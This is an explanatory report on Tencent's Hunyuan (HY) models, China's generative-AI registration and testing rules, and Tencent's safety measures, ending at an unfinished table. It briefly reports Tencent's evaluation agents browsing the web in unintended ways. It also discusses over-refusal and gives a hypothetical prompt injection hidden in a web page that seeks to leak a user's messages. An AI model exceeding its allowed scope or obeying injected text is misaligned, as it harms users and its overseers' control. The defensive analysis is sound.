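# Tencent's Hunyuan model and Tencent's approach to AI safety and compliance

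## What is Hunyuan, and what did Tencent launch in September 2023?

Hunyuan is a family of large AI models from Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging app WeChat. Tencent also makes video games and rents out computing power through its subsidiary Tencent Cloud. In September 2023, Tencent opened the first Hunyuan model to Chinese businesses. Later versions run its chatbot app, Yuanbao, and hundreds of its other services, by the company's count. According to Tencent's *Generative AI for Business Center Stage* (2023), the Chinese word *hunyuan* means the origin of all things, something without limit. Recent documentation such as Tencent Cloud's *Tencent HY* (2026) shortens the name to HY, and the newest versions are called Hy3 and Hy4.

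How Tencent can keep these models safe depends a good deal on how people access them, which has changed since the launch. In 2023, customers sent requests to models running on Tencent's machines. By November 2026, Tencent was publishing its flagship model as files that anyone could copy.

Cao (2023), in *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises*, defines a foundation model as a deep-learning algorithm that learns from masses of raw internet data and that developers can then adapt to many tasks. Hunyuan started out as a large language model, the kind of foundation model that produces text. Its *parameters* are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and their count is the usual rough measure of a model's size. *Tokens* are the pieces that software cuts text into before the model reads it. In *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), the Tencent Hunyuan Team's technical paper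 on a later version, a token averages about three characters. An *API* (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to a model on someone else's servers and receive the reply. *Weights* is effectively another word for parameters. A developer who releases "open weights" publishes them online so that other people can run the model on their own hardware and alter it.

### The launch

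Tencent was using the Hunyuan name before the public heard much of it. 王's *分钟级大模型应用搭建*, a Tencent Cloud slide deck, dates a first Hunyuan language model to 2021–2022 and says the advertising, meetings and documents businesses were connecting to Hunyuan in May 2023. At the start of August, as internal testing widened, Tencent said it had developed the model "from scratch" and was trying it out in Tencent Cloud, Tencent Meeting and Tencent Docs, according to CIOTechOutlook's *It is Expanding Testing of 'Hunyuan' AI model+ Says China's Tencent* (2023). Maginative's *China Begins Testing "Hunyuan" AI Model Internally* adds games, search and financial technology to the list. Employees were also invited to try a chatbot named HunYuan Aide, which ran on a web page or inside WeChat, according to KrASIA. On 16 August, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the model was among the best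 in China and would launch later in the year, TechNode (2023) reported.

Tencent unveiled Hunyuan three weeks later, on 7 September, at its annual Global Digital Ecosystem Summit in Shenzhen. In its launch release, Tencent said the model had more than 100 billion parameters, was trained on more than two trillion tokens, and was connected to 50 of the company's own products. For comparison, Ye, reporting for Reuters, put OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 at 175 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 at 70 billion. Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice president, counted more than 130 large language models in China by July and spoke of "a war of a hundred models".

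"Connected" covers a range of uses. Tencent Meeting had an assistant that wrote up minutes, and Tencent Docs could draft standard documents. Cao reported that programmers inside the company used Hunyuan to help write code and customer service staff used it to answer queries. But Gao's *China's tech giant Tencent releases a large language model Hunyuan* describes internal testing in over 50 products, so the count of connected products probably includes trials as well as finished features.

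Outside Tencent, enterprises in China could use the model through an API on Tencent Cloud or fine-tune it there by training it further on their own data. Tencent also offered more than 50 ready-made models for industries such as finance and education. Gao's report describes Hunyuan as "available to the public" from that day, which is misleading because the release was for Tencent Cloud's business customers. The consumer chatbot was still on hold, as Cao's headline stated.

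Tencent gave commercial reasons for starting with business customers. Dowson Tong, who heads its cloud division, argued that a general-purpose model may not know enough about a company's products, and that businesses care most about costs, efficiency and protecting private data. A chatbot for the general public also needed regulatory clearance, and Beijing had granted the first approvals only that August, to companies including Baidu and SenseTime.

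### What Tencent claimed for the model

Two of Tencent's launch-day claims bear on safety. The company said that Hunyuan hallucinated, or presented something false as fact, 30% less than Llama 2. The figure appears in both Ye's report and Asia Business Daily's *Tencent, with 1.3 Billion WeChat Users, Launches AI Chatbot HunYuan*. The latter also quotes the research team as saying this was because it had trained the model for "truth-seeking" rather than for memorising questions and answers. Tencent also said, according to Gao, that Hunyuan could increase its refusal rate by 20% when facing improper questions.

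Both numbers are Tencent's own, and it is hard to know what they measured. The launch release contains neither, and the press accounts that report them don't describe the test questions or scoring method. Ye noted that nobody had independently verified Tencent's claims. The accounts also give different comparisons. Ye reports 30% less hallucination than Llama 2, Gao reports 30–50% less fabrication than ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0, and Tencent Cloud Developer's *What Is Tencent’s Hunyuan LLM and How Is It Shaping AI Applications?* reports 30–50% less than "leading open-source models". These would be quite different achievements, since GPT-4 was a much stronger model than Llama 2.

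A percentage reduction also means little without the starting rate. If Llama 2 invented something in 40 out of 100 answers, a 30% reduction would leave 28, and a user would still have to check every answer. The refusal figure also lacks a baseline, and Gao's report does not define "improper" or give the rate at which Hunyuan refused harmless questions by mistake. That rate matters because a model can refuse more improper questions by refusing more of everything.

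Tencent also said that Hunyuan beat ChatGPT at writing texts of several thousand words and at certain maths problems. All of these comparisons are now outdated, since the rival models are old and Tencent has replaced its own model several times.

A University of Hong Kong ranking of 37 models on hallucination (HKU, 2025) provides later evidence, though it tested later models. Hunyuan-T1, Tencent's reasoning model of that year, came joint 14th with a score of 65, level with DeepSeek-V3, and Hunyuan-TurboS came joint 20th with 60. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer Llama, came 36th with 45. This outside test therefore placed Tencent ahead of a Meta model, two years and several generations after the original claim, but in the middle of the field overall.

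Tencent's most recent figures are somewhat more informative than those of 2023 because they give actual rates and use a named model as the baseline. In the release for Hy4, Tencent said that the hallucination rate had fallen from 12.95% in the preview version to 7.2%, and errors from unsupported assumptions from 23.1% to 5.6%. These figures still come from internal evaluations.

### Yuanbao and the later models

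For its first months, the consumer assistant ran only on computers and in WeChat mini-programs, according to moomoo. Tencent scheduled a standalone app, Yuanbao, for release on 30 May 2024. *Development trends of large models and Tencent’s independent innovation practice* (Si, 2024) describes it as an assistant for everyday life and work. Si, who heads Tencent's research institute, also reported that nearly 700 internal businesses were using Hunyuan, compared with 50 products at launch. By January 2026, Tencent Cloud (2026) counted more than 900 internal uses.

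The underlying model had changed design by then. Since February 2024, Tencent's flagship has been a *mixture of experts*. This design splits much of the network into blocks called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of them to process each token, whereas an ordinary network uses every parameter for every token. The parameters used for a given token are called *active parameters*. Hunyuan-Large, for instance, has 16 specialised experts and one shared expert. Each token goes through the shared expert and the specialised expert that scores highest for it, which together with the rest of the active network use 52 billion of the model's 389 billion parameters. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes, while the total number determines how much memory the model takes up.

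| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public Hunyuan | 7 September 2023 | over 100 billion | not stated |
| Mixture-of-experts flagship | February 2024 | about 1 trillion | not stated |
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 389 billion | 52 billion |
| Hunyuan 2.0 | by January 2026 | 406 billion | 32 billion |
| Hy3 | July 2026 | 295 billion | 21 billion |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion |
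| Hy4 | 4 November 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion |

Tencent reported these sizes. Tencent Cloud gives the size of Hunyuan 2.0, and Tencent (2026) gives that of the Hy4 preview. The independent developer Simon Willison gives the same sizes for Hy3 and Hy4 preview, and calls the step between them a big increase in *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026). Total size has not risen with every release, since Hy3 is smaller than Hunyuan-Large, which is almost two years older.

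Hunyuan's development changed direction in 2026 under Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. Since Yao took charge, the team has stopped pursuing high benchmark rankings, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). Users noticed that scores on some standard tests were missing. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 21 November, the team replied that those tests were too old to distinguish good models from one another, and that it relied on newer tests and varied internal evaluations. It expects the next generation to be considerably larger.

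Hy4 can also do more than its predecessors. The preview accepted only text, while the November version understands images and video and can operate a computer, either through typed commands or by using the windows and buttons on screen. Operating a computer raises safety questions that generating meeting minutes did not.

### From Tencent's servers to anyone's

As long as Hunyuan ran only on Tencent Cloud, Tencent could screen customers' prompts and the model's answers, cut off customers who misused it, or quickly replace the model with a corrected version. Tencent kept most of this control even when customers fine-tuned the model, because they did so on its platform.

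Hunyuan-Large was an early break with that arrangement for the language models. Tencent released its weights in November 2024, though *Mixture of Experts Pulls Ahead* notes that the free licence excluded developers in the European Union. According to the Hunyuan-Large paper, Tencent filtered the training text for toxicity, among other criteria, and anonymised private data. After the main training, it trained the model on more than a million example tasks, with the stated aim that it should align with human values "under most circumstances", and then on judgements of which answers were better. The paper's results tables cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following, but include no measure of how the model responds to dangerous requests.

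In 2026 open release became Tencent's standard practice. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and a system card, a report on the model's safety tests, within days. It released both on 20 November. The licence allows commercial use and modification, as TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported. Earlier that week, Tencent had released the weights of the smaller Hy4 flash, two days after adding the model to its apps and API, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). After these releases, every language model in the Hy series was open, as 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) points out.

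The November package also included the pre-trained base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Refusals normally come from that later training, so someone who starts from the base model may have few of them to remove. The finished version can also be retrained, and the model card for the Hy4 preview includes a guide to fine-tuning. Any developer that releases weights gives up the same controls. Tencent can still filter what passes through Yuanbao or its own API, but a copy on someone else's server has only the safeguards that remain in its weights and any the new operator adds.

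In the same model card, Tencent writes, "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks". The faults it lists are mild, such as reasoning for too long and checking work too often, and the approach is reasonable enough for those. It is much less suitable for dangerous faults, because Tencent can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

Hardware limits who can use those copies directly. The Hy4 preview is a 1.56-terabyte download, by Willison's figures, compared with 598 gigabytes for Hy3, and Tencent's instructions split even a compressed version across eight graphics processors. An ordinary home computer can't run it, but companies, universities or well-funded criminals could, and the licence lets any firm with the machines sell access to everyone else.

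## What did Chinese law require before the public could use Hunyuan?

Since 15 August 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep illegal content out of the output. This duty comes mainly from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies that July. Tencent had to carry out a security assessment and register the service with the CAC before it could open a Hunyuan chatbot to everyone.

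### Which services the rules cover

Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, note that the regulators added this exemption after public comments on their April draft. Under the exemption, Tencent's programmers could use Hunyuan at work without the company registering it first.

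Sales to other businesses are less clear, because Article 22 counts supplying a model through an API as providing a service. Two more Han Kun lawyers, Xie and Zhao, argued in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), a week after the rules took effect, that business products are not automatically exempt. If a customer builds Hunyuan into a help-desk bot that anybody can use, regulators may well treat Tencent as serving the public. Test versions are not automatically exempt either, especially once they have many users.

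### What Tencent became responsible for

Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". This is the Communist Party's official list of twelve, dating from 2012:

- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness

China's constitution has committed the state to promoting these values since 2018. They are too broad to test a chatbot against, so the part of Article 4 that can be applied in practice is the list of banned content that follows. It covers inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security, harming the nation's image, and promoting separatism, terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred. The list also includes violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".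 The official testing standard later sorted such content into eight categories under the heading of violating core socialist values, though none of them concerns values such as dedication or friendliness.

The article is binding. Under Article 21, regulators punish violations through existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty for a violation, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses to make them or the case is serious.

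The rest of Article 4 is closer to what other countries require of AI companies. Providers must take steps against discrimination and respect intellectual property and privacy. The April draft would also have required output to be "true and accurate", a standard no language model could have met. According to Duan and colleagues, the final text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. Hunyuan's hallucinations therefore did not automatically put Tencent in breach of that clause.

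Article 7 requires companies to get training data and any underlying model from lawful sources, and to have the person's consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Hunyuan's training text is too long for people to read, so Tencent has to rely on automatic filters and spot checks.

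Article 12 requires labels on generated content such as images and video, under earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for media that algorithms generate or alter.

Article 14 applies once a service is running. If Tencent discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. Regulators dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining. If Tencent discovers a user doing something illegal with Hunyuan, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter. Article 11 forbids providers from illegally keeping or sharing users' input, but it doesn't prevent Tencent from reporting a user when Article 14 requires it.

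Under Article 19 of the official Chinese text, regulators can also ask for the sources, size and types of the training data, the rules for labelling it, and an explanation of how the algorithm works.

### How registration works

Article 17 of the Interim Measures adds a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The Measures do not define that phrase. To interpret it, Xie and Zhao use a 2018 regulation that lists forums, chat rooms, public accounts, livestreams and mini-programs, and they advise a broad reading. A service may qualify just by being open to unspecified users. Hunyuan's consumer assistant ran in WeChat mini-programs, so it would very likely be covered.

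The company submits the algorithm filing through a CAC website. The filing describes the algorithm and where the company uses it, and includes the company's own safety assessment. Officials have 30 working days to decide, but Xie and Zhao found that two to three months was normal because officials often asked for corrections.

Registration of the model itself, known as *bei'an*, is more demanding. An undated Guangzhou city government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps for companies in Guangdong, Tencent's home province:

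1. The company gets the form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own model and prepares the documents. These include the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
2. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it or the paperwork and applies again.
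3. The office passes successful applications to the CAC, which repeats the document review and carries out a technical review of its own.
4. The CAC issues a registration number and adds the service to a public list.

The company also gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation rules switched on and one without. Presumably this lets officials see what the model produces by itself and how much the filters catch, which is a more thorough check than reading the company's report.

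Apps that directly call an already registered model go through a lighter procedure, *dengji* or listing. This would cover, for example, a retailer whose shopping assistant sends customers' questions to Hunyuan through Tencent Cloud. According to the Guangzhou guide, such a company does not have to submit a security assessment report. GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025) reports that local internet offices handle these cases. The app must also display the name and number of the registered model it uses, according to a Beijing notice republished by 智通財經 (2025). Tencent's own registration therefore saves its cloud customers a good deal of work. Companies that retrain Hunyuan's open weights are in a less certain position, because the model they offer differs somewhat from the one the CAC examined.

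### Hunyuan's approval

Baidu and SenseTime released their chatbots at the end of August 2023, after the first approvals that month, according to TechCentral's *Tencent to unveil AI chatbot* (2023). The South China Morning Post's *Tencent to launch AI foundation model for ChatGPT-like applications* attributed a new round of launch announcements to the approvals. Tencent opened Hunyuan to businesses on 7 September but had not yet released its chatbot to the public. On 15 September, it announced that it would launch the model to the public following regulatory approval, according to Deccan Herald's *Tencent to launch AI model to public after regulatory approval* (2023), a Reuters report.

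That wording leaves some doubt about whether Tencent already had the approval. TechNode's *Tencent claims Hunyuan AI model surpasses GPT-3.5 in Chinese in recent upgrade* (2023) resolves this by dating the approval to within days of the September debut. By late October, Tencent was also offering the public a Hunyuan text-to-image feature. Neither report gives the exact date of the CAC's decision or the service's registered name. According to DataGuidance's *China* (2024), the CAC did not announce the release of its register information, with model names, companies and numbers, until 2 April 2024. In September 2023, the public evidence for Hunyuan's approval was mostly Tencent's own announcement.

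Tencent most likely launched what it could on the planned date, starting with businesses, and added the public service once it was approved. It gave commercial reasons for starting with businesses, and it held the launch at an annual summit whose date did not depend on the CAC. Approval followed so soon that Tencent had almost certainly applied before the summit. The dates also fit a deliberate use of the Article 2 exemption, but they don't show that this was Tencent's reason. The exemption was also a weak basis for selling API access, given Xie and Zhao's warning about customers who serve the public.

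### What the tests measure

In August 2023, Xie and Zhao could find no detailed rules for assessing the security of generative AI. Companies were already undergoing substantial reviews of their staffing, data security and content moderation, but there were no published thresholds for passing. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published numerical thresholds in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 29 February 2024, more than five months after Hunyuan's approval. The first draft, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also came after the approval, in October 2023. Regulators may have used similar tests on Hunyuan in September, but its approval does not show that it met these thresholds.

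The document names 31 risks. Eight are about core socialist values, nine about discrimination, five about commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven about other people's rights, and two about inaccurate or useless answers. In the table, "clean" means containing none of these risks.

| What the company checks | Size of the list or question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
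| Keywords for filtering | at least 10,000 | none | none |
| Training data, checked by people | none | 4,000 items | at least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | none | 10% of the data | at least 98% clean |
| The model's answers | at least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean |
| Questions it should refuse | at least 500 questions | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
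| Questions it should answer | at least 500 questions | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

Suppose a chatbot gives 930 clean answers to 1,000 test questions. It passes with 93%, though the other 70 answers contained something from the list. The company has to reach 90% in each of three separate checks, by human reviewers, keyword matching and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories). The chatbot then refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 97%, and passes again. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7%, and fails. The developer has to reduce those refusals without letting the chatbot answer more than 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

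This pairing addresses the problem with Tencent's launch-day claim about refusals, where a higher refusal rate could have meant that the model also refused more harmless questions. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refuses all political questions can fail. It has to answer the required questions while avoiding everything on the list of 31 risks.

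The keyword list is weighted towards the same subjects. The document recommends at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, which leaves the provider to choose the other 7,500. The provider should update the list at least once a week. If a user enters three illegal or "unhealthy" inputs in a row, or five in a day, the provider must take measures such as suspending their service.

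The minimum sizes for the keyword list and the main question bank are recommendations, but the pass marks are requirements. A company can test itself if its responsible managers sign the report. If the company misses a requirement, it can record that, explain what it has done and submit a plan for meeting the requirement. The report would then conclude that the company "partially" meets the requirements. The document does not specify whether a service with that result can still be registered.

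*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took over on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the numbers in the table, but only the 90% mark for clean answers is in the main text. The list sizes and the two refusal rates moved to an appendix "for reference". Companies must still suspend users who keep entering illegal material, but they now set and announce the limit themselves. The standard also adds regular checks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

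The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, points out that such standards become mandatory in practice when regulators refer to them in enforcement. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard, and DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 standard. Tencent is not listed as a drafter of either.

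### Duties added since 2023

The labelling rules have changed most. Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling measures have required AI-generated content to carry a notice that users can see or hear, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. The measures also cover text from chatbots, whereas Article 12 mentioned only images and video as examples. Platforms must also check for labels on the content they distribute, so Tencent has duties both as the developer of Hunyuan and as the owner of WeChat.

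Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They added the law's first article on AI, which commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets no new test for Hunyuan, but the amendments also raised the maximum fines. Article 21 of the Interim Measures relies on the Cybersecurity Law for its penalties, so a breach could now cost Tencent more.

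### A censorship licence or a safety check?

Registration works like a licence in practice, although Duan and colleagues observed that Chinese law had set no administrative licence for generative AI services as such. When Mercedes-Benz registered a voice assistant, the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) described several national authorities reviewing the model and called it "approved for operation". Enforcement began before the Interim Measures took effect. Xie and Zhao report that a leading app store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, telling developers that they lacked the required permits.

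People who see the system as censorship can cite the content of the tests. In introducing its translation of TC260's 2024 document, CSET describes the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history as specific to "the tightly censored Chinese internet". A draft companion standard on training data, which CSET also translated, lists violations of core socialist values as the first risk. The 2024 document also bars companies from training on information that China's cybersecurity rules block, so models need less filtering later.

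One can argue that the process is a workable safety check, partly because it covers the other 23 risks, which include bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and partly because many services pass it. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that companies had registered 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. GMT8 Press counts 611 by 1 November 2025, along with 306 apps under the lighter procedure. The process clearly does not stop companies from launching chatbots. But these figures count only services that passed, so they don't show how many applicants gave up or how much applicants changed their models to pass.

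Both descriptions are accurate, but politics has more weight. The refusal test has to cover only the core-values and discrimination categories, so a company could meet the minimum coverage without asking its model any questions about leaking someone's medical records. Not all of the test is political censorship, because those categories include terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, which most developers elsewhere also try to block.

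The larger gap is in dangerous capabilities. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it did not include these among the 31 risks or set a test for them. A question about making a weapon might count under terrorism or endangering another person's health, but the tests do not measure how much a model would help a capable attacker. The 2025 standard drops the 2024 passage on these capabilities from its requirements.

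These rules also don't settle what should happen when a company publishes its model's weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) finds that China's regulations for domestically hosted services are unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could eventually push Beijing to restrict open releases, but as of August 2026 it had not decided how to balance openness against control.

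## What does Tencent say it does to keep its AI safe, and how does Tech for Good come in?

Chinese law lets companies choose most of their own methods for keeping AI safe. Tencent says it has safeguards at every stage of building and running its AI, and that its mission, Tech for Good, is their foundation. Most of the detail comes from Tencent's annual reports and a speech by one of its executives, which describe the methods at some length but give very few results.

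### What Tech for Good is

Tencent was already calling "Technology for Good" its mission statement in May 2019. According to *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* (Lau, 2019), Seng Yee Lau, a senior executive vice president, had just proposed "AI for Good" at a summit in Dubai, applying the same idea to AI. Tencent's current slogan is "Value for Users, Tech for Good".

Much of the Tech for Good spending goes to social projects. Tencent's Sustainable Social Value programme, which began in 2021, pays for basic science and develops projects with charities. Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* says the money comes from investment gains and is separate from spending on product research and development. We can therefore infer little from a large social budget about how much Tencent spends on making Hunyuan safe.

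The board's Corporate Governance Committee oversees environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. It meets twice a year with an ESG working group that the chief strategy officer and chief financial officer co-chair. None of the working group's five special committees is dedicated to AI. They cover privacy and data security, biodiversity, diversity, supply chains and communication.

A different part of the company handles AI. An AI Technical Committee assesses the security of AI projects and gives guidance on their governance. It reports to a group-wide Technical Committee, whose job includes carrying the mission into product development, according to the Chinese edition of Tencent's report, *2025年环境、社会及管治报告*. The AI committee's members are the technical leads of Tencent's business groups, so they probably know the systems better than anyone else, but they are also judging work that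 their own groups want to release.

### The written commitments

Tencent's AI data security policy came out in September 2023, the month of the Hunyuan launch, according to the business school IMD. The fullest description is in *Tencent case study* (2023) by Federated Hermes, an investment manager that had been pressing Tencent on AI ethics since 2019. The policy requires every business in the group to minimise the data it uses, comply with the law and sort data into categories. Its four guiding principles are availability, reliability, comprehensibility and controllability.

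In its ESG report for 2023, Tencent also lists an evaluation and approval system for new generative AI products and features. This could matter more than the data policy, since whoever approves a feature can presumably reject it. But in the chapter on AI, Tencent doesn't disclose who makes these decisions, what criteria they use or how many features they have rejected.

In December 2024, Tencent signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Tencent says it was among the first signatories and that the measures include setting up security teams, assessing safety, protecting data and being more transparent. It says it gives priority to evaluation benchmarks, supply chain security and testing applications. Some of this overlaps with official requirements, as CSET notes that China's 2024 testing standard added a supply chain security assessment.

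Tencent's description of the commitments mentions no inspector, deadline or penalty. The company has presented its practices to others in the industry, which exposes them to some peer scrutiny, but this is much weaker than an audit. The English report calls the document the "AI Security Commitment", but the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the commitment may cover keeping hackers out, how the model behaves, or both.

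Tencent formalised its Responsible AI Principles in 2025. There are five, which Tencent also publishes on its website. In shortened form:

1. AI should always serve humanity, in line with Tech for Good.
2. Tencent will keep improving its management of AI risks, including those to privacy, data security and fairness, and the risk of misuse.
3. It will identify and respond to risks during development, deployment and operation, and will set "safety red lines".
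4. It will tell users what AI can and cannot do, using clear explanations or labels.
5. It will work with others on technical standards and responsible AI.

The third principle is potentially the strongest, because a red line should be something the company won't cross even for profit. But the principles don't list any red lines, so a reader can't tell whether any of them would stop Tencent from releasing a model that could help design a biological weapon, or whether they all concern content that is already illegal.

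### The English and Chinese texts

Tencent makes nearly the same promises in both editions, though the English wording is a little stronger in places. In the English version of the third principle, Tencent says it can "identify" hazards rapidly. In the Chinese version, it promises only to respond rapidly once it has found them, which is a smaller promise because a company may not notice a problem for months.

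The English text describes design choices that "ensure models are aligned with human values and judgements". The Chinese adds 尽可能, "as far as possible", which is more realistic. In English, Tencent also promises "full adherence" to the applicable legal rules before release, while in Chinese it says only that the model must meet them. These differences probably come from translation rather than a decision to promise foreign readers more.

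The English and Chinese texts match on users' expectations. But where the English text has "identifiers", the Chinese text has *biaoshi*, the word China's rules on AI-generated content also use for labels. This makes it easier for Chinese readers to see that part of the fourth principle is already a legal duty.

Tencent's principles cover very little of the political side of its content controls. Tencent does not name core socialist values in the five principles or the AI chapter of either edition, even though the law requires Hunyuan to uphold them. It refers instead to human values, ethics and regulatory requirements. Its list of content banned from its platforms includes violence, fraud, terrorism, hate speech, self-harm and pornography, but not subversion or harm to the nation's image, which the Interim Measures ban. Those would come under the general ban on illegal content.

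### How the safeguards work

Tencent's safeguards have three purposes. *Content security* keeps illegal, politically forbidden or harmful material out of users' prompts and the model's responses. *Data security* protects training data, model files and conversations from theft or tampering. *Alignment* means training the model to behave as intended, so that it refuses a harmful request even if no filter catches it. Each can succeed while another fails, so a chatbot could keep every conversation private and still give a suicidal user dangerous advice.

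Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice president and its editor-in-chief, described the safeguards at a cybersecurity forum in Jinan on 15 September 2026. According to *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重* (Zhao, 2026), there are three stages:

1. **Training.** Tencent separates computing resources into a secure zone, so that data from training, data cleaning and live use do not mix. The aim is to prevent leaks of training data and model files.
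2. **Inference**, when the trained model produces answers. The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. This should stop an intruder from reading or altering the information while the model works on it.
3. **Use.** A firewall that Tencent built for language models checks what goes in and what comes out. It looks for attacks such as *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make the model disobey its operator. Separate risk-control platforms filter the content.

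A user might ask Yuanbao to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to reveal the user's earlier messages. The firewall should detect the instruction on the way in or the leaked messages on the way out. If it misses the instruction, whether the model follows it depends on the model's training. If the firewall also misses the leaked messages, trusted hardware won't help, because it protects the computation from outsiders and doesn't check the answer.

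Zhu's first two stages cover data security, while the third combines defence against attacks with content security. Zhao's account of the speech does not mention alignment, even under training. In the 2025 report, however, Tencent says it uses two common alignment methods to bring models closer to ethical standards. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers, and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. The Hunyuan-Large paper describes similar training. Alignment deserves more attention than it gets, because it is the only one of these safeguards that stays with the model when someone else runs a copy.

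#### Testing before and after release

Tencent says it also attacks its own models to find weaknesses, a practice known as *red-teaming*. In the 2023 report, Tencent describes following new attack techniques in academic research, reproducing them and trying them on Hunyuan. Its claim that this ensured the model's security at release is too strong, because red-teaming can find faults but can't show that none remain. The report also doesn't give the number of attacks that succeeded.

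By 2025, the process had become more formal. Technical, security, operations and legal staff review a model together before launch. After launch, Tencent uses automated monitoring and manual sampling to track the model's accuracy, stability and fairness and to check for inappropriate content. Users can report problems inside the product, and technical teams use the reports to adjust the model. To address hallucinations, Tencent says it adds verification steps that vary by use, but it gives no figures for how well they work.

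#### Agents

An agent can do damage through its actions, so checking its text is not enough. Zhu described three further layers of defence for agents. The first is a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach and blocks abnormal operations in real time. The second requires the agent to get authorisation for each tool separately and records what it does. The third is a check of add-on skills from other companies, which Tencent's security team carries out with the suppliers.

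These measures are sensible, and Zhao reports that Tencent also sells security products built around similar ideas. A month after the speech, Tencent said that agents it was using to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). Having a design for controlling agents did not guarantee that Tencent's own agents stayed within bounds.

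### What outsiders have checked

Tencent has received several outside assessments, but they mostly examine its management or the general quality of its models. On 1 September 2023, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave Hunyuan a "Trustworthy AI" certificate. Tencent says the assessment covered the service platform, model development and model capability. That December, Hunyuan was among the first models to pass a national test of compliance with large-model standards. Tencent says the model did exceptionally well in generality, intelligence and security but reports no scores.

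Tencent Cloud's certificate under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, has a similar limit. An auditor can confirm that a company has procedures for assessing risks and follows them, but certification does not measure how often the resulting model gives a dangerous answer.

Tencent has also helped write some of the tests. In November 2023, it launched a security benchmark for language models, covering prompt attacks and content, with Tsinghua University and OWASP China, the Chinese branch of a software security organisation. It was later a key drafter of two international standards for testing the security of generative AI. Tencent's expertise is useful to the field, but a good Hunyuan score on a test Tencent helped design would be weaker evidence than a good score on a test designed by others.

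The University of Hong Kong's hallucination ranking is more informative, because outsiders tested named Hunyuan models and published the scores. But it measured factual reliability, so it doesn't show whether Hunyuan refuses the right questions. Judging that would require both refusal rates from the official testing standard, measured separately for Yuanbao and for the bare model. None of the certificates provides these numbers.

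### Does the mission add anything to the law?

A mission could strengthen safety by adding a duty that the law doesn't impose, setting a target that outsiders can check, or giving someone grounds to stop a release. The table compares the five principles with the closest duties in Chinese law.

| Principle | Closest legal duty | What the principle adds |
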